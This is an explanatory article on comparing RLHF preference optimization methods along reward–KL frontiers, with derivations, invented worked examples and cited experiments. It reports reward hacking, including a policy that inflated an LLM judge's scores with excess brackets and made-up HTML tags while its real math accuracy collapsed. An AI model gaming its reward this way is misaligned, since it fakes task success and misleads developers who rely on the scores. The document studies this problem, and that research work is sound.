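# Comparing preference optimization methods along reward–KL frontiers

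## What is a reward–KL frontier?

A reward–KL frontier is a curve that shows how much reward a method for training language models reaches at each distance from the starting model. Researchers use these curves to compare preference optimization methods, which train a model to give answers that people, or an automatic judge used in their place, rate more highly. This training raises the answers' scores but also moves the model away from its starting point, and a table of final scores doesn't show how far each model moved.

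Preference optimization comes late in training, after a developer has trained the model on a large body of text and, usually, fine-tuned it on written examples of good answers. The resulting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, which here are responses. Preference optimization then trains the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses, and a label showing which response a person or another model preferred.

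Many methods first fit a reward model to these pairs. The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. It is usually fitted by assuming the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response A beats response B is σ(reward of A − reward of B), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Under this assumption, a response whose reward is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 2 higher wins 88%. The probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so rewards have no natural zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted every reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* so that the reference policy's average reward was 0.

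A reward model is fitted to limited data to estimate what people want, and its score is called the proxy reward. To test whether real quality rises with the proxy reward, an experiment also needs a gold reward, the score from a stronger evaluator (a larger reward model, an LLM judge or people). Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and check proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

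### The shared objective and its solution

The distance in these plots is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(y|x) for the probability that the reference policy gives response y to prompt x, and π(y|x) for the same probability under the trained policy. Then

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / p(y|x)],

where the sum runs over all possible responses and the logarithm is natural, which makes the unit the nat. The divergence is 0 when the two policies agree. At 1 nat, a response drawn from the trained policy is on (geometric) average about 2.7 times as likely under that policy as under the reference policy. The direction matters. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, this version applies a large penalty when the trained policy puts substantial probability on responses that the reference policy makes unlikely. Dropping responses is cheap by comparison: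 a policy that discards half of the reference policy's probability mass and rescales the rest has moved only 0.69 nats. For a text of many tokens the log ratio is a sum over tokens, which experimenters estimate from samples.

Most preference optimization methods start from one objective, averaged over prompts:

maximize expected reward − β · KL(π‖p).

The coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Without this penalty, the model would learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves variety and keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Some developers fix β, and others adjust it during training to keep the divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes.

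The objective has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026) gives a compact derivation. Fix a prompt, and treat the probability of each response as a free variable, subject to the probabilities summing to 1. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] = r(x, y)/β + a constant, where r is the reward. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives

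π*(y|x) = p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses. The objective is strictly concave for any β above zero, so there is no other maximum. In words: multiply each reference probability by exp(reward/β), then renormalize. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at probability zero, whatever its reward.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards 1 and 0, and the reference policy gives each with probability 0.5. Expected reward is then the probability of the better response, which starts at 0.5.

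- At β = 1 the expected reward is 0.731, at a KL divergence of 0.111 nats.
- At β = 0.5 it is 0.881, at 0.328 nats.
- At β = 0.25 it is 0.982, at 0.603 nats.

As β approaches zero, the probability that the policy gives the better response approaches 1, and the curve ends at a reward of 1 and a divergence of log 2, or 0.693 nats. Reward rises more slowly as divergence grows. The first 0.111 nats of divergence add 0.231 to the reward, while the last 0.09 add less than 0.02.

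These points lie on the ideal frontier, which gives the highest expected reward any policy can achieve at each KL divergence. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that maximizing reward under a limit on KL has the same solutions as maximizing the objective with its KL penalty, with every β corresponding to some limit and vice versa. Sweeping β from infinity down to zero therefore traces the whole ideal curve.

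The example is too small to show a bad method, because with only two responses, any shift toward the better one falls on the ideal curve. A real model can move away from its reference policy in many ways that don't increase reward. For example, switching from American to British spelling measurably increases KL divergence but probably doesn't increase reward.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-n

We cannot sample from π* directly when the responses are ordinary texts, because Z(x) sums over all possible continuations and their number grows exponentially with length. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes this obstacle. Practical methods approximate π* in quite different ways.

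Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the current model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and those of worse-than-expected responses less likely. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the KL penalty applies to each token. PPO also clips its updates. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a small fraction from its value under the policy that wrote the samples, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, stress that clipping is separate from the KL penalty, because clipping keeps the model close to its own recent version, for stability, while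 the penalty keeps it close to the reference policy.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) solved the closed-form solution for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). In a preference pair both responses answer the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimize on a fixed set of pairs:

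−log σ(β · [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the other]),

where "log-ratio" means log[π(y|x)/p(y|x)]. DPO is the best-known direct alignment algorithm. Others keep the bracketed margin and change the function around it: IPO uses a squared error and SLiC a hinge loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained all three losses at seven values of β, and IPO generally ended at a lower KL divergence than the others for the same β. Equal β, in other words, does not mean equal distance, and anyone who wants to know the distance has to measure it.

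Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without training the policy. Gao and colleagues computed its KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The divergence grows slowly, while sampling compute grows in proportion to n. Best-of-n comes close to the ideal frontier. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, proved that the two converge as responses get longer, under the strong assumption that each token is independent of the ones before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves a similar convergence for a class of models with memory.

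### Three things that papers call a frontier

In theoretical work, the frontier is the ideal curve for a given reward and reference policy, and it does not depend on the training method. Yang and colleagues point out that the ideal policy dominates every alternative by definition. They also prove that if a policy stays within a given KL budget and its expected reward falls short of the ideal by at most ε, then its KL divergence from the ideal policy is at most ε/β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient corresponding to that budget. Two methods that both come close to the ideal reward within the same budget must therefore have produced nearly the same policy, even if their training differed greatly.

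Experimental papers sometimes use "frontier" for the trajectory of a single run, which starts at zero KL with the reference policy's reward and gains a point at each checkpoint. Gao and colleagues use the word this way when they report that varying the KL penalty in PPO did not change the frontier of gold reward against KL. Their runs followed the same path, and a stronger penalty only made them converge at an earlier point on it, though they warn that this could be sensitive to hyperparameters.

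The remaining usage is the upper envelope over many runs, meaning the highest reward that a method reached at each level of KL divergence. The plot in the DPO paper (Rafailov et al., 2023) pools 22 training runs across several methods, with a checkpoint evaluated every 100 steps. The runs vary the setting that controls how conservative each method is (target KL values of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO, β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO). Other papers pool fewer checkpoints. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for example, compares a new algorithm with PPO on what it calls a Pareto frontier, but it plots only end-of-training models and uses Gaussian smoothing to turn the points into a curve. Such a curve runs through the middle of the points, so it describes a typical run rather than the best one.

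Comparing methods requires the envelope, so "frontier" is best reserved for it, with "ideal frontier" used for the theoretical curve and "trajectory" for a single run. Apart from measurement error, the envelope can never lie above the ideal frontier for the same reward and reference policy. It also depends on how extensively someone searched, since an extra run can raise it but cannot lower it.

### Why the ideal curve rises and gold reward can fall

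The ideal frontier cannot slope downward, because a larger KL budget permits every policy that a smaller one does. As the budget grows, the best available reward either rises or has already reached its maximum. This holds only if the plotted reward is the one the policy optimizes. Methods optimize the proxy reward, but readers usually care about the gold reward.

Adding a third response to the earlier example is enough to separate the two. Suppose the reference policy gives the good and mediocre responses probability 0.495 each, and a bad response probability 0.01. Their gold rewards are 1, 0 and 0, respectively. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the bad response a 2, perhaps because its training data included few such responses. The exact solution for this faulty proxy reward then behaves as follows.

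| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0 | 0.515 | 0.495 |
| 1 | 0.131 | 0.780 | 0.703 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 1.011 | 0.778 |
| 0.25 | 1.996 | 1.511 | 0.471 |

Proxy reward rises throughout as β falls. Gold reward rises at first, while the policy mostly moves probability from the mediocre response to the good one. It peaks near β = 0.5 and ends below where it started, because the bad response has grown from 1% of the output to 52%. Every row is the exact optimum for its β, so the decline in gold reward is not an optimization failure.

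When 1/β increases slightly, the expected value of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the optimized reward under the current policy. For the optimized reward itself, this covariance is a variance, which is never negative, so the curve rises. For gold reward, the covariance can have either sign. Gold reward rises while responses that score higher on the optimized reward also tend to have higher gold reward, and it peaks where the covariance reaches zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for a softened version of best-of-n, which picks randomly among the n samples but favors high scores. For ordinary best-of-n, they show that, under stated conditions, gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. It can therefore decline from the first step instead of rising and then falling.

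A reward model can be this wrong partly because its training data cover some options poorly. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes a case with three options in which the data compare the best option with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. That single comparison has a 0.27 probability of favoring the third option. If it does, a reward model fitted to convergence scores the third option infinitely higher than the best, and a policy that optimizes this reward without constraint ends with a true reward of zero.

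Mild random error in the proxy reward is not enough to make gold reward fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals a normally distributed gold reward plus independent normal noise, gold reward lags behind the proxy but keeps rising with it. They attribute the fall seen in practice mainly to a shift in the responses. For instance, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data but stop being better at lengths the data never contained. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this pattern, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behavior but the correlation breaks down under optimization.

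Direct alignment algorithms show the same hump-shaped curve, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to judge summaries and found that win rates for DPO, IPO and SLiC rose and then fell as the KL budget grew, though the largest IPO model showed little or no decline. In runs with looser budgets, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of the training data.

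## How can the stopping point decide which method wins?

Gold reward often rises during training and then falls, so the score of a single checkpoint depends on how far the run had gone. The size of this effect depends on the shape of the reward curve, which Gao and colleagues measured in the experiment introduced above.

### The fitted curve

They fine-tuned GPT-3 models for two epochs on human-written demonstrations to get their reference policies. To make preference data, they had a policy answer each prompt twice and always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels were much less noisy than human ones. They fitted each proxy to 90,000 of these comparisons and used PPO without a KL penalty to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against it. Afterwards they rescaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold reward of 1 is one standard deviation above the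 reference policy's average.

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. Gold reward in the PPO runs closely followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. A larger a makes the early rise steeper, and a larger b makes the curve bend down sooner. The slope is a − b − b log d, which reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1. The peak is therefore at

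d = exp(a/b − 1).

At that point a − b log d equals b, so the peak gold reward is R = b·d. Beyond the peak, the reward falls and returns to the reference policy's level at d = exp(a/b), which is e times the peak's d. A run has therefore lost all its gains once its KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak, whatever the values of a and b.

The formula cannot be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried other forms, including some with a finite slope there, but found they fitted or extrapolated worse.

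As the proxy grew, a stayed nearly constant and b fell, so larger proxies gave later and higher peaks. Two curves with the same a meet at KL 1, and the larger proxy wins at any later stopping point. Its lead grows with KL. If b is 0.3 for the larger proxy and 0.4 for the smaller one, the gap is 0.14 at KL 4 and 1.08 at KL 36. A researcher who stopped early could conclude that a larger proxy hardly helps.

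Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found something similar in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, when they repeated the experiment with open models. They compared single reward models with ensembles of five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. An ensemble's scores can be combined by taking the lowest, or by taking the average and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Their standard run lasted 3,000 PPO steps. The policy moved more slowly with the largest proxies (1.3 billion parameters), so they also trained for 6,000 steps, and the difference between ensembles and single models became clearer.

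### Two methods whose curves cross

Changing the training method, unlike enlarging the proxy, could plausibly shift both constants. Suppose method A has a = 1 and b = 0.4, while method B has a = 1.2 and b = 0.6. These numbers are invented, and Gao and colleagues fitted this formula only to PPO, but the example illustrates what can happen when one method's reward rises faster at first and the other's keeps rising for longer.

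| Both runs stop at | Gold reward, method A | Gold reward, method B |
|---|---|---|
| KL 4 | 1.45 | 1.57 |
| KL 7.4 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| KL 20 | 1.79 | 1.35 |
| KL 54.6 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

The curves cross where 1 − 0.4 log d = 1.2 − 0.6 log d, which gives log d = 1 and a KL divergence of 7.4. B also peaks there, while A peaks at KL 20. A researcher who stops both runs at KL 4 will accurately report that B is about 8% better, and one who stops both at KL 20 will accurately report that A is 33% better.

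If one run of method A stops at KL 4 and another at KL 20, their gold rewards are 1.45 and 1.79, a 24% difference, although the method is the same. That gap of 0.35 is nearly three times the gap between A and B at KL 4. If a results table listed the two runs under different names, most readers would take the second for a real improvement.

Unequal stopping points can also make the worse method look better. If A stops at KL 4 and B stops at its peak, B's gold reward is 13% higher, even though A's peak gold reward is higher than B's.

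### Is a KL penalty more than early stopping?

Many proposed variants keep the policy closer to the reference policy than the baseline does. The simplest way to do this is to raise the KL penalty coefficient β. Gao and colleagues tested this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. KL divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps without a penalty, but leveled off with a stronger one. The runs still followed one curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so the penalty acted much like early stopping.

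The stopping point matters for any comparison at a fixed step. Suppose an unpenalized run on method A's curve reaches KL 81 by the last step, where its gold reward is 1.09, while a penalized run settles at KL 20 with a gold reward of 1.79. The penalized variant looks 64% better, but the unpenalized run passed through the same point earlier, and a checkpoint saved there would have matched it. At a step before the unpenalized run's gold reward peaked, the same penalty would have made the variant look worse.

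The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL divergence, as one would expect from an objective that favors the most proxy reward per nat. But the additional proxy reward brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so the gap between the two widened, and Gao and colleagues left the penalty off in all their other experiments. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the result to mean that explicit penalties change little compared with stopping at a KL threshold. It adds that a higher proxy reward implies a different policy, so two checkpoints with the same gold reward and KL can still give different answers.

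Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on hyperparameters. They also noted that PPO itself discourages the policy from moving far from its own recent version, which slows the growth of KL divergence from the reference policy. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, and they did not know why.

Later work is divided. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* states the opposite as a general rule: a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance, though the model may need more steps to reach that distance. Coste and colleagues found that a single reward model, trained on data with a quarter of the labels flipped, needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, and that this penalty reduced performance considerably. The two more cautious kinds of ensemble needed a penalty of only 0.01, with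 no notable loss of performance. A strong penalty would be expected to reduce performance if it stopped the run before the peak, so this result is compatible with the early-stopping account but does not test it.

The most direct evidence against the account comes from Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 model to follow instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge, and they applied early stopping to every run, based on its win rate during training. If a penalty did nothing beyond early stopping, the unpenalized runs should have done about as well as the penalized ones. They did worse at all three sizes:

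| Win rate against reference responses | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty, early stopping | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, early stopping | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |

Some of this advantage may come from tuning. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength at each model size, whereas a run without a penalty has no such setting to tune. But this seems unlikely to explain a lead of 4 to 9 points at every size. A difference in the training algorithm may matter more. They used a relative of PPO that scores each response against the average for its prompt, and they made only one update per batch of responses, so the training lacked PPO's restraint on moving away from the recent policy. An explicit penalty may therefore have made more difference than it did in the 2022 experiment, but no one has isolated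 this factor.

The same paper reports a second experiment, on summarizing Reddit posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model. Here the team periodically replaced the penalty's reference with the current policy. On a plot of gold score against KL divergence from the initial model, these resets beat every fixed β they tried. In theory the resets should achieve nothing new, because by the exact solution given earlier, each round multiplies the current probabilities by exp(r/β), so i rounds give the same policy as a single penalty of β/i. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model the resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model they made almost no difference (82.0% against 82.5%).

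Ackermann and colleagues suggest that long training between resets steers the policy toward flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely change the proxy reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. Even if this explanation is wrong, the result shows that gold reward can depend on more than KL divergence. It is consistent with the narrower claim by Gao and colleagues that changing the strength of a fixed penalty does not move the curve.

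*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) draws a similar distinction. A KL limit keeps the policy within a certain distance of the reference policy in every direction, but the region where a reward model is reliable extends further in some directions than in others. The paper's method, BSPO, estimates that region directly and discourages the policy from leaving it. With ordinary KL penalties of several strengths, gold reward rose consistently only near the reference policy, while BSPO avoided overoptimization at larger divergences too. Checkpoint choice alone could not produce this difference between the methods.

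*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a very strong penalty of 0.5 could make PPO training collapse, not just stop early. Below that strength, moderate penalties increased the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it, while larger ones reduced it. A ranking of reward models can therefore depend on the penalty too.

The early-stopping result is best treated as a finding about one PPO set-up. Still, when a paper claims that a more conservative variant is better, a sensible default is to assume that the variant only stops sooner. If that is true, its reward–KL curve will match the baseline's, but if the variant does more than that, its curve will lie above.

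### What the usual stopping rules favor

A fixed number of steps is the easiest rule to apply, but it gives every method the same number of updates, not the same KL divergence. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly as the square of the step count, so its square root, d, grows roughly in proportion to the steps, at a rate that differs between methods. For example, if one run of method A gains 1 unit of d per 1,000 steps and another gains 2, the faster run has the higher reward after 2,000 steps, 1.78 to 1.45. After 6,000 steps, the slower run leads by 1.70 to 0.07. Short step budgets favor methods that move fast, while long ones favor methods that move slowly or whose curves stay flat near the top.

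Training speed can be a misleading way to compare methods. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* plots its algorithm against PPO during training, and on a dialogue dataset the new algorithm sometimes lags slightly. But the two look very similar on a plot of final reward against KL divergence over a range of penalty strengths. Both plots use the reward model's score, which is a proxy, so similar scores may not mean similar quality. Reference resets would do badly under a short step budget, because their benefit appears only after training has continued well past the point where the reward stops rising.

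Stopping every method after the same number of epochs causes a similar problem, and it also doesn't give each method the same amount of training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so the number of updates in it depends on the dataset and batch sizes. DPO passes over response pairs, while PPO passes over prompts and may also make several passes over each batch of sampled responses (Coste and colleagues used four). The rule favors methods that change the model slowly per pass, such as DPO with a large β. Direct alignment runs with a weak KL constraint can peak well before the first epoch ends, so this rule scores them after they have begun to decline.

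Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward tends to select the end of the run, because proxy reward usually keeps rising after gold reward has peaked. This rule favors whichever method best exploits the reward model. In the KL-penalty experiment, it would even have favored the penalized runs over unpenalized runs at the same KL divergence, although the extra proxy reward came with no extra gold reward.

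Ackermann and colleagues report a more drastic case. They trained models on grade-school math problems, using a small LLM judge to reward correctness. Without regularization, the judge's scores for a 0.5-billion-parameter model rose sharply while its real accuracy peaked early, because the model learned to get high scores by adding excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way fell from 37.5% accuracy before training to 1.9% at the end, while a run with a KL penalty finished at 55.5%. The judge's score would have been a very poor guide to when to stop. Direct alignment algorithms also have no separate reward model, so a stopping rule based on the reward model's score cannot treat them and PPO alike.

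Comparing methods at a target KL removes differences in speed. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes it as common practice to compare reinforcement learning variants at a fixed KL distance from the initial model, with the aim of getting the most reward for the least divergence. If two penalty strengths share one curve, this comparison correctly gives a tie. But it covers only one point on each curve. In the crossing example, a low target favors method B, whose reward rises steeply at the start, while a high target favors method A, which peaks later. A result at one target therefore doesn't show how the methods compare at another.

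The right target may also depend on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the problem as choosing among responses with normally distributed gold rewards, given M noisy or exact comparisons and a KL budget K. They prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

leaving aside a factor for how many of the comparisons bear on a given prompt. While K is below log M, a larger budget allows more gain. Beyond that, the data cannot support any more, and further optimization risks overoptimizing the proxy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times the data only about doubles the useful budget.

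Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the peak gold reward fitted √log M with an R² of 0.992, though plain log M did almost as well at 0.990. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and trained no policies. PPO uses far more KL for a similar gain, so their budgets in nats do not apply to it. The direction of the effect probably does, which makes a single KL target unfair when the methods being compared learned from different amounts of data, because a low target leaves part of the larger dataset's benefit unused.

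The last common rule is to keep the checkpoint with the best validation score. If the validation score is close to gold reward, each method stops near its own peak, and method A wins the invented example by 1.79 to 1.63. This is usually the fairest of the five rules for someone who wants the best model and does not mind how far it has moved. The rule does not account for A needing KL 20 to reach its peak while B needed only 7.4. It also requires a trustworthy evaluator during development, which a proxy reward was meant to replace. When scores are noisy, the highest score among many checkpoints is partly luck, so the rule favors methods with more checkpoints, more runs or more erratic scores, unless the final score comes from a fresh set of prompts.

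Tuning the penalty can indirectly apply this rule. For their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues fixed the number of steps but gave each method the penalty that produced the best final gold reward. If a penalty acts like early stopping, this amounts to choosing a separate stopping point for each method.

Picking the best checkpoint also hides how much a method degrades when trained too long. When Coste and colleagues extended their runs to 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty, the ensembles stayed close to their best gold reward. A single reward model with an equally high but narrower peak would get the same score under this rule. A developer without a reliable gold score would still value the ensembles' stability, because it makes choosing a stopping point much less risky.

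## How is a frontier measured?

Plotting every checkpoint removes the need to choose a stopping rule, but it makes the experiment larger, because each method needs several training runs and each checkpoint needs estimates of reward and KL divergence. The best-known example is the sentiment experiment in the DPO paper by Rafailov and colleagues, which is small enough to follow from start to finish.

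### From training runs to a curve

The task is to continue a movie review so that it comes out positive. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on IMDb reviews to get the reference policy, and used the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review as the prompt. A sentiment classifier supplied the gold reward and also labelled the preference data. The reference policy wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and the classifier marked the higher-scoring continuation in each of the six possible pairs as preferred. DPO trained directly on these 150,000 pairs, while PPO trained against a reward model fitted to them.

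The next step is to sweep the setting that controls how far each method moves from the reference policy. Training once at each of several values spreads the runs along the KL axis. PPO used the four target KLs listed earlier, and DPO used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The sweep also covered fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, and "unlikelihood" training, which raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. It also included two implementations of PPO-GT, a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly. If all three kinds of PPO ran at all four targets, the methods with four settings account for 20 of the 22 runs, leaving two for plain fine-tuning, whose runs differed only in random seed.

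A target KL roughly sets where a PPO run should end, but β affects the final KL only indirectly, so it is worth checking that the sweep spreads the runs out. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used a similar sentiment task to test DiscoPOP, a variant of the DPO loss that GPT-4 proposed. They report that both DPO and DiscoPOP tended toward higher KL and lower reward at β values of 0.5 and 1.0. In the exact solution, KL falls as β rises, so this result is another reason to measure KL instead of inferring it from β.

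Rafailov and colleagues evaluated each run every 100 steps until it converged, computing the average classifier score and average KL divergence on a set of test prompts. It is good practice to use the same held-out prompts for every checkpoint, since one method may otherwise get easier prompts. However, evaluating at equal step intervals doesn't trace every method's trajectory in equal detail. The paper's default batch for DPO was 64 pairs, and its PPO implementation used 1,024 samples per step. At those sizes, DPO trains on 6,400 pairs between evaluations, while PPO trains on about 102,000 samples and can more easily pass its peak between them.

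A run's trajectory joins its checkpoints in training order, while a method's envelope is drawn from all of its checkpoints pooled together. The envelope is commonly drawn as a Pareto front, which keeps a point only if no other point has at least as much reward at a lower KL. This curve never slopes downward, so it hides overoptimization. The alternative is to divide the KL axis into bands and take the highest reward in each. The resulting curve can fall, which makes it more informative when the vertical axis shows gold reward.

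Straight lines between neighboring points on the envelope are valid. A policy that picks one of the two checkpoints at random for each response has an expected reward on the line, and its KL divergence is no greater than the line's value because KL divergence is convex. No similar argument justifies extending the curve past a method's last point.

### What DPO's win over PPO rested on

Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO had the highest reward at every KL value, and that its tradeoff "strictly dominates" PPO's. On a frontier plot, strict dominance means that one method's envelope is higher wherever both have points. DPO's envelope came from four values of β and PPO's from four target KL values, apparently with one run per setting. The description of the experiment omits the number of test prompts, so a reader can't work out the error on each point.

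PPO-GT optimized the plotted reward itself, yet it did worse than DPO, which learned only which of two continuations scored higher, not by how much. PPO can do badly when it trains against a learned reward model that is wrong, but that can't explain this result because PPO-GT didn't use one. Both methods had the same ideal frontier, so PPO-GT fell short of what its own objective allowed.

That shortfall could come from the PPO algorithm, its implementation or its hyperparameters. The experiment can't separate these because the sweep varied only how conservative each method was. The paper's own PPO code improved on the off-the-shelf version by normalizing rewards and tuning further, which suggests that these choices mattered. The safest reading is that DPO beat these particular versions of PPO on this task. Later PPO–DPO comparisons give a better idea of how far tuning could change that result.

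The task also limits what one can conclude. The classifier that scored the responses had also labelled every training pair, so the preference data matched the gold reward. Human labels are less consistent and may reflect preferences that the final evaluation misses. Sentiment is also easy to maximize. Once nearly every review is positive, little reward is left to gain, and methods differ mainly in how much KL they needed to get there. A method that reaches high reward with little KL on this task may not be good at finding better answers to a hard question.

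Even a known reward is the true reward only because the experiment defines it that way. Rafailov and colleagues switched to a larger language model and a larger classifier because the default language model wrote low-quality text and the default classifier gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. If a policy learned to write odd text that the larger classifier also scored highly, the plot would show it as an improvement.

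Summarization and dialogue had no known reward, so the DPO paper used GPT-4 as the judge and reported win rates instead of a frontier. On Reddit summaries, DPO won about 61% of comparisons against human-written summaries and PPO won 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. These win rates support DPO on a more realistic task, but they have no KL axis, so they are open to the stopping-point problem.

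### Estimating KL divergence from samples

The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses drawn from the trained policy, so one can estimate it by sampling. For each sampled response, one adds up the token log-probabilities under each model and subtracts the reference policy's total from the trained policy's. The mean of these differences over many responses is an unbiased estimate. The estimate can be negative by chance, although the true divergence is never negative.

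The responses used to estimate the KL divergence must come from the trained policy. Software for DPO routinely computes log-ratios for the preferred and rejected responses in the training data, but averaging those doesn't estimate the KL divergence, because the trained policy didn't generate those responses. Sampling at a temperature below 1 or discarding unlikely tokens causes a similar problem, because it changes the distribution and the unmodified model's log-probabilities no longer match the samples. A plausible value doesn't show that the sampling was correct. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for one common estimator, tokens from any other source still give a nonnegative number, but it estimates neither direction of the KL divergence.

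The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the log-ratio divided by the square root of the number of responses. With a standard deviation of 8 nats and 256 responses, it is 8/16 = 0.5 nats, and a 95% interval extends about 1 nat in each direction. Halving the error takes 1,024 responses. On method A's invented curve from the previous section, a 0.5-nat error at KL 4 can look like a difference of about 0.04 in gold reward, which is a third of the gap between A and B there.

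*Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves that for two nearby distributions, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the log-ratio. If the log-ratios follow a normal distribution, the relation is exact at any distance, because the average of p/π over the trained policy's responses must equal 1. Their standard deviation is then √(2·KL), or 1.4 nats at KL 1 and 4.5 nats at KL 10. With 256 responses, the standard error of the KL estimate is 0.09 nats (9%) at KL 1 and 0.28 nats (3%) at KL 10. A standard deviation of 8 nats corresponds to a KL of 32, so seeing it at a much lower KL suggests that a few prompts or responses account for most of the divergence.

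In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) trained a GPT-2 model with DPO on the IMDb task. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts, so they could see how much a KL estimate from fewer responses would vary.

| KL estimate ± standard deviation (nats) | 1 response per prompt | 10 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-ratio | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
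| With Schulman's correction, at full strength | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
| With Schulman's correction, at fitted strength | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact KL at each token | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

An error of 0.16 nats over 512 responses implies a typical spread of about 3.6 nats among responses to the same prompt, close to the 3.7 the rule of thumb gives. These figures are for a fixed set of 512 prompts, and a new set would add more variation. For a given number of responses, sampling one response to each of many prompts is therefore better than sampling many responses to a few.

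### Lower-variance estimators

The correction in the table, which John Schulman proposed in 2020, adds p(y|x)/π(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio. This term averages zero over the trained policy's responses, so the expected value doesn't change, and the corrected value for each response is never negative. However, a response that the reference policy gives far more often than the trained policy does can distort the average. If a response has a log-ratio of −8, then p/π is e⁸, or about 2,981, and that one response adds nearly 12 nats to the average over 256 responses.

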